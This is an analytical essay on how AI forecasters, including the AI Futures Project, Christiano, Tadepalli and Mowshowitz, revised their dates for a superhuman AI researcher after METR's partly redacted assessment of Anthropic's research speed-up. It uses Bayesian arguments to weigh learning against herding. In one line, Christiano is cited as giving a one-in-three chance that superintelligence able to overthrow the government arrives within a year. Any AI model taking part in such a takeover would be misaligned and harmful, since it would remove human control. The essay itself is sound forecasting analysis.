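METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than other companies do.

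METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers saw "signs of life". According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

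News reports left out some of this caution. According to the summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. The summary doesn't mention well-specified tasks.

Outsiders cannot check the central claims. Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential, and METR says it redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and most of the reasons for the 80% figure. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR said the public would have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

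METR's judgement deserves some trust. It took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of the company's models for the work, and it disclosed that one member of the team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the staff survey behind that conclusion was weak. But METR needs access to AI companies, and acknowledges that it could lose some of that access by criticising redactions.

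Anthropic's private figures supported the same conclusion. In August it said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. METR and Anthropic both used Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

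### Why the assessment moved the Project

Lifland and colleagues published their update on 10 November and said METR's assessment had influenced it most. If progress runs at 1.9 times its old rate, and AI causes 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The speed-up also came five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario.

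This was a sharp reversal from earlier in the year, when Second Thoughts noted that, by the group's own figures, the speed-up from AI was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted by then. AI's contribution may have grown very fast since then, but the earlier figure was also an educated guess, and some of the reversal probably corrects that guess.

A 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress implies that researchers are working much more than 1.7 times as fast, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She now works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

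1. AI improves through more training compute and through better algorithms. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses 2 to 3 times, to allow for doubt about how much of the acceleration AI caused.
2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and experimental computing stays on trend, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
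3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed keeps growing. Cotra's rough estimate for today is 10 times.

Anthropic's staff had informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra thought matched surprisingly well.

The Project then estimated in several ways when a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive.

| Method | Predicted arrival of a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
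| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growing share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving itself | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the Project's own model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | Median of February 2027 |

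For the last method, the forecasters took the many possible futures produced by the group's model and kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. But with Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than one future in 25 had a speed-up that large. The date of February 2027 therefore comes from a small, unusual share of the futures in a model that had just failed, and the forecasters could not establish why. The dates became later when the futures also had to match a smaller speed-up in May. The simpler methods are easier to follow, but several depend on Anthropic's figures or its staff's impressions, so those could all be wrong for the same reason.

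All the forecasters behind the update now expected a SAR to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development a great deal. They gave TED-AI, which would beat top experts at virtually every cognitive task, a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Lifland's median for an automated coder, a less demanding milestone than a SAR, had been January 2030, so his date for a SAR must have moved more than two years earlier in under three months.

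### Who else moved, and who did not

On 16 November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released an interview with Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board. According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano saw a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would arrive within a year if nobody slowed down. Christiano was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI.

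Patel had argued for a year and a half that AI models' poor ability to learn was limiting their usefulness. But he now expects superintelligence by 2030, a view he defends in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

In 2023, Davidson modelled AI's feedback on its own development. His *Updates from METR report* (2026) calls the assessment strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. AI had produced more research labour than he expected, but a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold progress back later. He described himself as less bullish than the AI Futures Project.

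Others hardly moved, or stayed far from the Project's dates. Late in the month, Kokotajlo debated the AI researcher Ege Erdil. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50% (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil's median for full automation was still 2040.

The statistician Olle Häggström clearly relies on Christiano's judgment. In *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026), he says that the interview with Christiano added to his reasons for expecting change within months, and that Christiano's standing gives his words considerable weight. Deferring to someone who knows more can be sensible, but anyone who has already taken Christiano's view into account learns little more from Häggström's.

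### What else could explain the acceleration

The blogger Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, then changed his mind. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that experimental compute, the computing power that researchers use to test ideas, could explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but Tadepalli noticed that it did not rule out experimental compute.

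His argument uses a model by Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives as

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (experimental compute)^0.45.

At the low end of Cotra's first estimate, algorithms have to improve 2.5 times as fast. If experimental compute stays on trend, labour must be 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3, times as effective. If experimental compute is twice its trend level, that alone makes software progress 2^0.45, or 1.37, times as fast, so labour has to be only about 3 times as effective. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic very probably did raise experimental compute, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to let them run more experiments. When he assumed that Anthropic had raised it in proportion, AI's share of the acceleration fell below 50%.

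This is a serious objection to the 80% figure, but outsiders don't have the data to settle it. METR saw internal figures that Tadepalli did not, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the estimate. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between improving models and making them safe. If Tadepalli is right, the acceleration may be harder to sustain, because a company has only so much compute it can move from other work to experiments.

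Tadepalli also doubts the speed-ups that staff report. METR treated the 12-fold figure as very loose evidence, since it came from polls in which staff reacted to a Slack message with emoji. Tadepalli had used 7 in his own explainer, and he later worked out what that figure implies. In Greenblatt's model, a 7-fold labour speed-up is equivalent to having 7^(0.55/0.45), or about 10.8, times as much experimental compute, so Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of that compute to losing its best AI. If quadrupling the staff only doubles the pace of their work, the speed-up is also equivalent to having 49 times the staff, so Anthropic should prefer firing 98% of its researchers to losing the AI. Tadepalli suspects that few Anthropic researchers would agree to either trade.

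OpenAI had asked its researchers a question of this kind, and estimated that the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Both answers imply a speed-up of about 1.3. This supports Tadepalli's suspicion that people exaggerate when asked for a multiple, but 1.3 is probably too low for the total effect of AI, because the comparison was with an older model that was already useful. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be higher, though not nearly as high as 7.

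His remaining objection is about the step from a SAR to TED-AI. METR studied progress towards automating AI research. Many people who forecast late dates accept that AI may automate that research, but think it will then lack the data to master other subjects. METR's assessment gives them no reason to change their minds, so it supports the Project's forecast of a SAR better than its forecast of TED-AI.

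Google DeepMind provided contrary evidence. In October, according to the news site Decrypt, it reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Tadepalli adds that Google's public models had recently caught up with OpenAI's and Anthropic's, which would be surprising if better internal AI gave its owner a decisive lead. He concedes that Google may still be behind on unreleased models. DeepMind had also spent more on compute, which could explain how it caught up. Its position became less clear on 29 November, when The News International reported that one of its leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in DeepMind's recent gains.

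Davidson had already answered part of Tadepalli's case. If progress has sped up and AI's labour is not the reason, then research effort must produce more progress than people thought, unless hiring or experimental compute also grew much faster. Either explanation should move someone's dates somewhat earlier. The Project can add that its first method requires only that the recent pace continue, not that AI speed up research any further. But if a temporary rise in experimental compute produced that pace, it is doubtful that the pace will continue for another year.

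### How much a rational forecaster should move

Large revisions are consistent with probability theory, even though they look suspicious. But a forecaster's current probability has to equal the average of her possible future ones, weighted by how likely each is, so she can't know in advance which way she will move on average. If she expects next month's evidence to raise her probability from 30% to 40%, she should say 40% today.

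A consistent forecaster need not move towards earlier and later dates equally often. Suppose she gives a SAR by the end of 2027 a 30% chance. She thinks there is a 10% chance that a striking report will appear this year and raise her probability to 66%. If none appears, she will lower it to 26%. The average is 0.1 × 66% + 0.9 × 26% = 30%, so she is consistent, although she will probably move down slightly. Such a forecaster would drift towards later dates for long stretches and occasionally jump to a much earlier one. The Project's shift towards later dates in 2025 and its jump in November 2026 are compatible with that pattern.

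The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed how much a rational forecaster's probability should be expected to move in total on a yes-or-no question. If she first gives "yes" a probability of p, the squares of all her changes until she learns the answer add up, on average, to p(1 − p). Each change is uncorrelated with the ones before it, so the expected sum of the squares equals the expected square of the total change from p to 0 or 1.

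For a forecaster who starts at 20%, the expected total of her squared changes is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A single jump from 20% to 60% contributes 0.4² = 0.16, which already equals that total, and she should still expect another 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 before the question closes. This doesn't show that she overreacted, because the rule concerns averages. A rational forecaster who starts at 20% can reach 60% at some point on up to a third of her questions. If she did so on most of them, she would be giving news too much weight.

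This test requires repeated probability forecasts on a large, fixed set of questions. The Project's published medians cover a few related milestones whose definitions have changed, so they are not enough on their own to show that the group revises its forecasts too much.

Bayes' theorem gives the right size for a single revision. In an invented case, a forecaster has 80% trust in a "slow" model, which gave the evidence a 4% chance, and 20% trust in a "fast" model, which gave it 30%. After seeing the evidence, her trust in the slow model should be

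(0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.30) = 0.032 / 0.092 ≈ 35%,

and her trust in the fast model should be about 65%. If the slow model gives a SAR by the end of 2027 a 20% chance and the fast one gives it 70%, her overall probability rises from 30% to 53%. She has nearly doubled it without making any mistake.

This calculation assumes that the evidence is sound. Suppose there is a 15% chance that an assessment like METR's would find such a speed-up even if none had happened. The probability of the finding is then 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.15 = 18.4% under the slow model and 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.15 = 40.5% under the fast model. Her trust in the slow model falls only to about 65%, and her probability of a SAR by the end of 2027 rises from 30% to 38%. How far she should move depends heavily on how reliable METR's finding is, which is hard for outsiders to judge because of the redactions.

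She can also go wrong by counting the finding more than once. In the simpler version of the example, the evidence multiplies the odds in favour of the fast model by 0.30 / 0.04 = 7.5, so reading METR's assessment justifies raising her trust in that model from 20% to 65%. If she then reads the Project's update and an interview with someone who has read both documents, and treats each as new evidence of equal strength, her trust rises to 93% and then 99% without justification.

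### Evidence that was already public

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the forecasters should have moved months earlier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he says the assessment surprised him very little because AI companies had been telling everyone the same thing. Six weeks earlier, a document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, while Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had already discussed signs of faster progress that spring, such as AI companies' revenue growing 8 times a year, compared with 4.7 times in 2025.

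If all this was public, a rational forecaster should have changed her dates in several steps and had less to change in November. Many people instead seem to have waited for METR. The delay was partly justified, because a company's claims about its own products deserve less trust than an outside evaluator's, and METR had criticised Anthropic's evidence in May. METR's assessment also included unreleased models, whose scores made it harder to attribute the acceleration to one unusually good model. But even someone who only half believed Anthropic's estimate of 1.5 times should have changed her forecast if she had thought 1.7 almost impossible.

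Mowshowitz was more cautious than the Project in forecasting, and put the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mowshowitz also worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than one possibility.

Tadepalli calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric". Some people wrote that METR's assessment had made them feel physically ill, and such reactions can spread without anyone checking the argument. If evidence of a speed-up at Anthropic should move forecast dates earlier, Google DeepMind's report of no significant speed-up should have moved them at least slightly later. The two shifts need not be equal. A SAR needs only one company to succeed, so a slow competitor is weaker evidence against an early date than a fast leader is for one. The asymmetry would be a clear fault only in people who ignored DeepMind's report altogether.

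### How to tell learning from herding

People who learn from evidence should change their forecasts most when it surprises them and least when they expected it. The reactions in November partly fit this pattern. The Project's forecasters, who had thought the speed-up very unlikely, changed their forecasts a lot, while Mowshowitz, who had expected something like it, made only minor changes. But people who follow a crowd would also bring their dates closer together, so it matters whether they can say which assumption changed, as Lifland and Davidson did in detail. Someone who says only that a respected colleague is now alarmed hasn't shown that they checked anything themselves.

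The forecasters were connected to one another. Cotra thanked Greenblatt for help with modelling and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. When she and Tadepalli first explained METR's finding, both used the speed-ups the staff had reported. One of the Project's methods came from Davidson. The forecasters may have caught some of each other's mistakes, but their conclusions still depend largely on one assessment of one company.

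To separate the two influences, a panel such as LEAP could ask forecasters for their probabilities, then show a random third of them METR's assessment, another third only the new dates of well-known forecasters, and the rest both. If the dates alone moved people as much as the assessment did, imitation could explain much of November's shift. If the group shown both moved much further than the group shown only the assessment, its members would probably be counting the same evidence twice.

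Forecasters who are learning should also be willing to reverse a change in their forecasts. In 2025 the Project moved its dates later, and Tadepalli withdrew much of his support for METR's conclusion within weeks of giving it. A harder case would be if Anthropic released figures showing that its experimental compute had grown at twice the usual rate. Anyone who had changed their forecast because of the 80% estimate should then reverse part of that change, and should be able to say now roughly how much.
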